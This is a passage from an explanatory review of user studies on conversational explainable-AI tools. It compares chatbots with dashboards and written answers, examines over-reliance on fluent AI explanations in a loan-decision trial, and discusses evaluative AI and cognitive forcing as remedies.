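In a later trial, reported in *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the expert with a program called EMCEE. They built it from LLaVA-1.5, a model that processes both pictures and text. LLaVA-1.5 generated practice conversations about explanations, a filter removed statements it classified as false, and the researchers trained the model on the rest. They repeated this several times.

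Sixty people took the same kind of test. Twenty talked to EMCEE, 20 talked to the original LLaVA-1.5, and 20 reread the material for 15 minutes. The table shows the average across the study's four explanation methods.

| What people did in between | Correct before | Correct after | Change in felt understanding (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to EMCEE | 46% | 67% | +1.3 |
| Talked to LLaVA-1.5 | 46% | 54% | +0.8 |
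| Reread the material | 45% | 47% | about 0 |

EMCEE's users got about one more question right out of five. The difference between the groups' improvements was statistically significant (p = 0.007). Both trials used LIME and Grad-CAM. With LIME, accuracy rose by 16 points with EMCEE and 15 with the human expert, and with Grad-CAM it rose by 12 and 10. This suggests that software can match an expert at this task, but only five people used EMCEE with each method, so the figures for each method are very uncertain.

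Both programs let people ask whatever they liked, but the quality of their answers differed. Raters judged 83% of a sample of EMCEE's answers to be factually correct, compared with 72% of LLaVA-1.5's. They also found EMCEE's answers easier to understand, especially when the question was about the heatmap on the screen. Being able to ask questions therefore helps much more when the answers are good. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and current models would probably do better without special training.

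LLaVA-1.5's users improved in accuracy less than half as much as EMCEE's users, but their sense of understanding rose more than half as much. With 20 people in each group, the exact ratios are unreliable. Still, a company that evaluated its chatbot only by asking customers whether they now understood would have judged LLaVA-1.5 quite successful.

### Finding an answer

Conversational systems have produced their largest gains on tests that let people use the system while they answer. In *TalkToModel* (2022), Slack and colleagues compared their chatbot with a popular open-source dashboard that could run similar analyses. Forty-five healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning used each tool to answer five questions about a model that predicts diabetes. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age in the prediction for a certain patient, and another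 was how many people the model had wrongly predicted to be free of diabetes.

| Participants | Tool | Questions they answered | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers | Dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% |
| Healthcare workers | TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% |
| Trained in machine learning | Dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% |
| Trained in machine learning | TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% |

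If unanswered questions count as wrong, the healthcare workers got about 79% right with the chatbot TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. They were also faster with the chatbot. Across all participants, the median time per question was 76 seconds with the chatbot and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

Much of the difference came from navigation. Two questions about the most important features for a single patient accounted for almost half of the healthcare workers' mistakes. To answer them with the dashboard, people had to open the right tab, select the patient and rank the features, whereas with TalkToModel they could ask in one sentence. One physical therapist complained that with a dashboard you have to search for information without knowing where it is. Even people trained in machine learning got more than a third of their dashboard answers wrong, which also suggests that the problem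 was finding the right display rather than a lack of technical knowledge.

Barbu and colleagues observed the same mistake when they compared their heart disease chatbot with a dashboard. Both tools ran identical explanation methods on the same decision tree. When asked which feature contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of five participants answered correctly with the chatbot. With the dashboard, all five named the feature most important to the model overall, though two noted that the question could be read either way. With both tools, everyone correctly answered the simpler questions, such as what the model predicted for a patient or what would happen if one value changed. The researchers had excluded five of the original ten participants for not completing the study properly, so the trial can't show how common the mistake is.

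This is an advantage, since a doctor who reads the wrong panel gets the wrong reason for a patient's prediction. But it comes from the chatbot choosing the correct display, and a dashboard that put "for this patient" above the relevant panel might provide much of the same benefit. All three participants whom Barbu and colleagues interviewed afterwards wanted a tool that combined the chatbot and the dashboard.

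### A better conversation about the same explanations

Nguyen and colleagues asked how much the quality of a conversation matters. Thirty lay people used the original TalkToModel and a version in which SimXAI handled the conversation. Both versions used the same data, model and explanation methods. Participants answered nine multiple-choice questions with each version.

| Measure | TalkToModel | With SimXAI |
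|---|---|---|
| Correct, leaving out "unable to answer" | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Correct, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Turns per conversation | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Turns per correct answer | 2.70 | 1.32 |
| Minutes of conversation | 7.4 | 5.8 |

Only the conversational part changed, so the improvement can't have come from better explanations. It shows that people do worse when a chatbot misunderstands them, because they have to notice the mistake and try again, or else they give the wrong answer.

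Nguyen and colleagues present the result as an improvement in people's understanding of how a model behaves. Participants answered questions about the number of features in the dataset, one patient's blood pressure, the three most important features, and what the model would predict if a value went up. However, they could put each question to the chatbot and copy its reply. Even the what-if questions, which resemble a simulation task, didn't require them to predict anything themselves.

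Accuracy on such tests also depends heavily on the questions. The healthcare workers in Slack and colleagues' study got 91.8% of their completed answers right with TalkToModel. Nguyen and colleagues' participants, who were lay people, got 59.0% with the same system and diabetes data. Some of their questions relied on the previous one, which TalkToModel handles poorly. A chatbot's high score may therefore only reflect easy questions.

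If Alex only wants to know what would happen after closing one loan, the chatbot's answer of 34 is enough. Understanding matters when Alex has to decide something without the chatbot, such as whether to pay for a sofa in instalments, which would count as a fourth loan. To test understanding, researchers have to take the chatbot away before they question people.

### A chatbot against written answers

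Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, did take it away, and they compared the chatbot with a stronger alternative than rereading. They recruited 42 people who made decisions at work in areas such as marketing and operations. The participants used an Explainable Boosting Machine, a readable model, which predicted how many bikes people would rent in a given hour. It displayed a curve for each feature, such as temperature or time of day.

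The researchers deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made mistakes that a careful person could find. For example, it predicted more rentals when the wind was strong. Participants first practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly. In each case, they saw the model's prediction and its curves, entered their own estimate and learned the true number. During this practice, one group could question a chatbot with access to the model, while the other could consult written questions and answers that the researchers had compiled from common questions in a pretest.

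Participants then estimated rentals for new cases without either form of help. They also answered eight questions about how the model behaved and eight about where it made large errors.

| Measure | Chatbot | Written answers | Guessing, or the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model's behaviour, share correct | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Questions about its errors, share correct | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
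| Average error in estimated rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 |

People in both groups made better estimates than the model, but no difference between the groups was statistically significant. Kruschel and colleagues would not expect this to change much with a far larger sample, because the differences were so small.

That conclusion is too strong for a trial of 42 people. Chatbot users scored about 3 percentage points higher on the questions about the model's behaviour. The reported t-value of 0.49 means this difference was about half its standard error, so the standard error was about 6 points. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, from about 9 points in favour of the written answers to about 15 points in favour of the chatbot. A 15-point gain would be more than one extra correct answer out of eight.

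The same calculation for the estimates gives a range from about 10 rentals better with the chatbot to about 15 worse. People improved on the model by 21 rentals on average, so the chatbot could have increased that improvement by almost half, or made people's estimates considerably worse, without this trial detecting it. If the true benefit were as large as in Mindlin and colleagues' trial, a study of this size would fail to detect it more than half the time.

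To show that two kinds of help are equivalent, researchers have to decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter. They then need enough participants for the whole confidence interval to fall within that limit. If the limit were 5 percentage points on the questions about the model and the true difference were near zero, this would take at least six times as many participants. Kruschel and colleagues call their results preliminary and plan a larger study.

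They suggest several reasons why the chatbot might have made no difference. Participants made only modest use of it, and the task may have been too simple to prompt many questions. The readable model may also have been clear enough without the chatbot. That would support Rudin's case, because a bank with a readable model would have less need for a chatbot. But the curves were at most enough to help people make better estimates, not to understand the model, since people correctly answered only about half of the questions about its behaviour and a third of those about its errors.

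Even the better estimates may not have depended much on the curves. Most people know that fewer cyclists go out in a strong wind, and the participants had seen the true number of rentals for 16 cases. Every group had the curves and at least one of the two kinds of help, so the trial can't separate these influences. The researchers plan to add a group without help and a group with a black-box model, which would show whether conversation helps more when people can't read the model.

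### What the trials are missing

Suh and colleagues counted how rarely researchers test explanations with people. In *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) reviewed 607 papers on explainable AI that did include a user study. Most of the studies were hard to reproduce, did not discuss their limitations, and lacked a baseline or placebo explanation for comparison. Most also poorly reflected real users and applications.

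The trials of conversational explainers do better on some of these points. All included a comparison, and several teams published their code or study materials. But none used a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains no useful information, as when a bank tells Alex that it refused the loan because the score was too low. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that people will be more satisfied with almost any explanation than with none, as long as it isn't obviously false. A study that compares an explanation with no explanation can therefore make a useless explanation look good.

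A placebo for conversational explanations could be a chatbot that replies politely and fluently but reveals nothing specific about the model. Researchers could use it to measure how much people's sense of understanding increases simply because they got a reply. This control matters less for simulation tasks, where people predict the model's output, because pleasant conversation alone shouldn't help them do that.

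None of the participants had anything at stake in the model's decision. They predicted strangers' incomes, compared pictures of animals and estimated bike rentals. The healthcare workers knew about diabetes, but the patient records came from a public dataset. Someone a bank has just refused may ask more persistent questions than a paid volunteer, or may be too upset to take in the answers. The researchers also tested people in the same session as the explanations, so the results don't show whether Alex would still remember the explanation when applying again six months later.

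### The trials compared

The table puts the trials in which people could still use the system during the test first.

| Trial | People analysed | Form of dialogue | Compared with | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TalkToModel* | 58 | Typed questions to a chatbot | Dashboard | Find answers | 92% correct against 66% among healthcare workers' completed answers |
| Barbu and colleagues | 5 | Typed questions to a chatbot | Dashboard with the same methods | Find answers | 4 of 5 against 0 of 5 on one question, little difference on simple ones |
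| Nguyen and colleagues | 30 | Typed questions to SimXAI | Older chatbot with the same methods | Find answers | 92% correct against 59% of completed answers |
| Mindlin and colleagues | 107 | Choice of set questions | Full written report | Predict the model, without help | Better with questions, p ≈ 0.004 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | 120 | Free conversation with an expert | Rereading | Choose the best of three models | About 12 points more improvement |
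| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 60 | Free conversation with software | Weaker chatbot, rereading | Choose the best of several models | Up 21 points, against 8 and 2 |
| Kruschel and colleagues | 42 | Typed questions to a chatbot | Written questions and answers | Answer questions about the model, without help | 50% against 47%, inconclusive |

Chatbots help most clearly with finding information, where a good one improved accuracy by 26 to 33 points over a dashboard or a weaker chatbot. People also learn something they can use afterwards, but the evidence for this comes from comparisons with rereading the same material or getting every explanation at once. The only trial that compared a chatbot with written answers to common questions found no clear difference and was too small to rule one out. The trials so far support giving people the answers they need in manageable amounts, but they haven't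 shown that a free conversation does this better than a well-written page.

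## The objection that conversation makes people rely on AI too much

A chatbot that teaches people no more than a well-written page could still make their decisions worse. Someone who asks their own question and gets a fluent answer may feel that they understand the model, and then stop checking its recommendations. Over-reliance means following a model's advice when the advice is wrong. A loan officer who over-relies on the bank's model refuses Alex because of two loans that Alex settled long ago. Alex can make a similar mistake by accepting the refusal because a chatbot explained it well.

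This objection holds only if explanations make people overestimate their understanding or trust the model too much, and if a conversation does this more than a fixed display.

### Feeling that one understands

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood various devices and natural phenomena, and then to explain them. People consistently lowered their ratings after trying. Rozenblit and Keil used the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's belief that they understand a mechanism better than they do. The illusion is weaker for facts and procedures. People can easily tell whether they know the capital of a country, but not whether their explanation of how a crossbow works is complete. They also tend to think they know how something works once they can name its parts.

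In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion in people who use AI explanations. Participants played private lenders on a fictional lending website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Colours showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction, according to SHAP. Participants could also load other requests, or invent an applicant and see the prediction. Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 without one. At each stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the features and 7 meant also knowing how they interact.

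| Stage | With a moderator | Without a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test on the model | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions, mostly simulation tasks. Participants got an average of 2.85 right with a moderator and 2.66 without one, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Most people's final rating was lower than the one they gave after exploring the explanations. Those without a moderator spent less time on the tasks and hardly changed their ratings until they saw their results.

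People feel less sure of themselves after doing badly on a hard test. The unmoderated group had also rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanation, so the explanations added less than half a point to confidence that was already too high. And because nobody took the test without explanations, the study can't show how much the explanations taught. Still, it shows that people can explore a model freely, try their own what-if questions and overestimate what they have learned. A chatbot that offers the same freedom may not prevent that overestimation.

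### Ten loan applications

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether conversation affects how people use a model's advice. The 306 participants each judged ten loan applicants. They read 11 facts about each applicant, decided whether the applicant was creditworthy, and named the three facts that had influenced them most. They then saw the AI's advice and could change their decision. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right on seven of the ten. In a pilot study, people without AI advice were right about 60% of the time.

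Everyone saw the same advice, but the five groups, of 61 or 62 people each, got different explanations:

- One group got only the advice.
- A second had a dashboard with five explanation methods, including SHAP, counterfactuals and a what-if tool.
- A third used the same methods in a scripted dialogue, choosing questions from buttons and menus.
- A fourth had an "evaluative" version of that dialogue, which steered people towards the three facts they had named.
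- A fifth could type any question to an agent based on the language model GPT-4, which chose a method and put the result into words.

To measure over-reliance, He and colleagues looked at cases where a person's first decision was right and the AI's advice was wrong:

self-reliance = correct first decisions kept despite wrong advice / all correct first decisions followed by wrong advice

A score of 1 means someone always kept their own correct decision, and 0 means they always gave it up. A matching measure shows how often someone switched when they were wrong at first and the AI was right.

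| Group | Kept a correct decision against wrong advice | Switched to correct advice | Final decisions correct | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0.57 | 0.35 | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.29 | 0.50 | 65% | 34 |
| Scripted dialogue | 0.23 | 0.60 | 67% | 52 |
| Evaluative dialogue | 0.26 | 0.52 | 64% | 45 |
| Language-model agent | 0.11 | 0.48 | 63% | 62 |

All four groups with explanations gave up correct decisions significantly more often than the group with advice alone. Most of that increase appeared with the dashboard, and the scripted dialogue was not significantly worse than the dashboard. These results therefore count against explanations in general more than against conversation. The agent's users, however, gave up correct decisions significantly more often than dashboard users, and they were not significantly better at accepting correct advice than people who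 had no explanation.

The accuracy of the final decisions did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059). People with explanations followed bad advice more often, but they also tended to follow good advice more often, and the AI gave more good advice than bad. Every group was less accurate than the AI, which was right 70% of the time, so participants in any group would have done better on average by accepting all ten recommendations. A bank that cares only about the number of correct decisions might not mind over-reliance on such a model. But if the bank employs a loan officer to catch the model's mistakes, an officer who sticks with a correct decision only one time in nine when the model wrongly disagrees does little to protect Alex.

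### How far the loan trial supports the objection

The result for the agent is the strongest evidence that fluent conversation does harm, but it is the least secure part of the trial. He and colleagues added this group as a follow-up, outside their preregistered plan. There were only three wrong recommendations, so each person had at most three chances to keep a correct decision. The agent's users also saw a different mix of explanations. They viewed plots of a feature's average effect about 4 times, compared with about 14 times in the scripted dialogues, and used SHAP, counterfactuals and the what-if tool more. Their over-reliance may therefore come partly from which explanations they saw, and not only from the agent's fluency.

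He and colleagues suspect that the illusion of explanatory depth caused the over-reliance. People who felt they understood the system better were indeed less likely to keep their correct decisions. But people who were generally inclined to trust automation also reported more understanding and gave up more correct decisions, so a trusting attitude could explain both. He and colleagues didn't test for the illusion directly by having people explain the model and then rate their understanding again.

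The scripted and evaluative dialogues brought no statistically significant gain in understanding or trust over the dashboard, although the abstract states that the conversational interface can increase both more than the dashboard does. On an objective measure of understanding, the agent's users did significantly worse than the other three groups that had explanations. This measure compares the three facts people named as important to their decision with SHAP's ranking for the model. It is imperfect, because someone who understood the model and disagreed with it would also score badly.

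Kruschel and colleagues nonetheless cite the trial in favour of dialogue, listing it with two other studies as early evidence of better objective understanding and higher trust. They also cite it to support the claim that conversation reduces the time people need to find information, although participants in the dialogue groups spent much longer on the study than dashboard users. Finally, they cite it as evidence of over-reliance, a claim the results support much better.

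The trial appeared in March 2025, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. A current model might explain more accurately and warn people when a prediction is uncertain. It might also be more persuasive, and a more fluent explanation doesn't give a loan officer a reason to doubt wrong advice. The participants were mostly lay people judging strangers for a bonus of five pence per correct decision. A loan officer who has to answer for defaults might check more carefully or be too busy to check at all.

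### Explanations and accuracy across 33 studies

The small differences in accuracy are typical of research on explanations. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies, from 27 articles, in which people chose between options and researchers could count the correct choices. The effect is a standardised mean difference, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between participants.

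People who received AI advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people without help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received the advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). A random person with explanations would therefore outscore a random person with advice alone about 52.5% of the time. Given the spread of scores in He and colleagues' trial, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations is about one more correct decision in every hundred.

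Even this may be too high. In the comparison with advice alone, the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and a non-significant 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect was 0.07 and no longer significant. Haag also found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples.

Haag's analysis doesn't isolate conversation, so it can't show whether dialogue would do better. It also measures accuracy rather than reliance, so an average effect near zero could mean that people ignored the explanations, or that explanations made them accept good and bad advice alike, as in the loan trial. The analysis does suggest that a chatbot that only makes existing explanations easier to get can do little to improve decisions.

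Explanations may help more when they make advice easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. An officer can easily check a what-if answer from Alex's formula, but checking a chatbot's well-worded reason for a neural network's prediction may be as hard as assessing the application.

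### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that people over-rely on AI partly because the system recommends something first and then defends it, which makes them fixate on that option. Miller compares this to a friend called Bluster, who always gives an opinion and then argues for it. Another friend, Prudence, asks what you are thinking of doing and tells you the points for and against it. Miller proposes building systems like Prudence, an approach called evaluative AI. The person proposes a hypothesis, and the system provides evidence on both sides without necessarily recommending anything.

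Suppose a loan officer reads Alex's file and thinks that Alex would repay. The system doesn't show a score or a recommendation, whereas a system like Bluster would begin with "refuse" and give three reasons. When the officer asks for the evidence, the system reports that the payment record, the utilisation and the three open loans all count against the officer's view, and that nothing in the data supports it. But the officer has seen a note that Alex settled two of the loans, and asks what the evidence would be with one loan. The number of loans now counts six points in Alex's favour, while payments count three points against Alex and utilisation counts six. The case is close, and much depends on whether the note is right, so the officer checks it.

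Miller supports the proposal with research on how experts decide. In a study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from people who quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the idea into a working method. They measure how strongly a fact xᵢ supports a hypothesis h by its weight of evidence:

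woe(h | xᵢ) = log( P(xᵢ | h) / P(xᵢ | not h) )

If 20% of borrowers who repaid and 40% of those who defaulted had three loans, then having three loans has a weight of log(0.2/0.4) = −0.69 for "Alex will repay" and +0.69 for "Alex will default". With only two possible outcomes, a chart with positive and negative bars therefore already shows both sides. Evaluative AI adds more when there are many options. Miller's example is a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses, which the system narrows to three for the doctor to compare.

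Le and colleagues tested the method on 302 people, who judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about half of them. One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without being told which price it supported. The third, the evaluative group, saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no recommendation.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
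|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence for a hidden recommendation | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53% | 24% |

The evaluative group took no longer than the others, and its members' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better. But the benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong. Compared with a recommendation, the evaluative display led people to agree with about 21 fewer of every hundred wrong predictions, but also about 7 fewer of every hundred correct ones. If those rates stayed the same, a recommendation would lead to more correct decisions whenever the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. This calculation favors the evaluative display because it assumes that everyone who avoided the wrong price chose the right one.

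Misleading evidence also remained a problem. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price, and participants followed it even though the actual price was high.

This trial involved no dialogue. The trial by He and colleagues did test an evaluative dialogue, which brought no significant gain in trust or appropriate reliance over the ordinary scripted dialogue. However, this was a weak test of Miller's idea, because participants still saw the AI's recommendation, and the dialogue compared their reasons with the AI's instead of helping them weigh evidence for their own decision. They also chose between only two options, the situation in which the method can add the least.

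*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares designs more directly. Its 290 participants judged whether a theme was present in a text. They worked without AI, with a recommendation alone, with a recommendation plus either an explanation or a way to explore alternatives, or with evidence alone. The study separately measures how well people can tell texts with the theme from texts without it and how readily they say that the theme is present. Designs that lead to similar performance can still bias people differently. Two loan officers may both be right 70% of the time, but one may mostly err by refusing people who would have repaid, which is the error that matters to Alex.

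Miller acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may also ignore evidence, and that weighing evidence takes more effort. The proposal is meant for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where someone is accountable and has time to think. A bank that handles thousands of small loans could reserve the proposal for cases close to the threshold.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

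A simpler remedy is cognitive forcing, which interrupts people to make them think before accepting advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve this purpose. An AI system can ask people to commit to a decision before they see its advice, make them wait 30 seconds for it, or show it only on request. Miller objects that such a system still gives its opinion as Bluster does, only after a pause.

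In the best-known experiments, by Buçinca and colleagues, such measures reduced over-reliance slightly compared with ordinary explanations, but they did not significantly improve overall performance, and participants liked them least. *An Experimental Comparison* describes the same trade-off, with people often finding the measures that did most to reduce over-reliance frustrating or cumbersome. Forcing can also make people reject good advice. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who made their own judgement first were less likely to use advice from an AI more accurate than they were.

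Forcing doesn't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of psychiatric risk assessment with 373 participants in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some researchers have found more bias towards the AI's answer with forcing than without it.

In the loan trial by He and colleagues, all participants had to make a decision before seeing the AI's advice, yet those given explanations still gave up most of their correct decisions when the AI was wrong. Committing to a decision early may not help much if a persuasive explanation follows.

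Chromik and colleagues' procedure suggests a different interruption. People's confidence fell most reliably when they saw how few of the model's predictions they had guessed correctly, and most participants said the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding. Before its loan officers rely on a chatbot's explanations, a bank could ask them to predict the model's output for a few applicants and then show them the results. Chromik and colleagues didn't test whether people who have learned how little they understand question the model's advice more.
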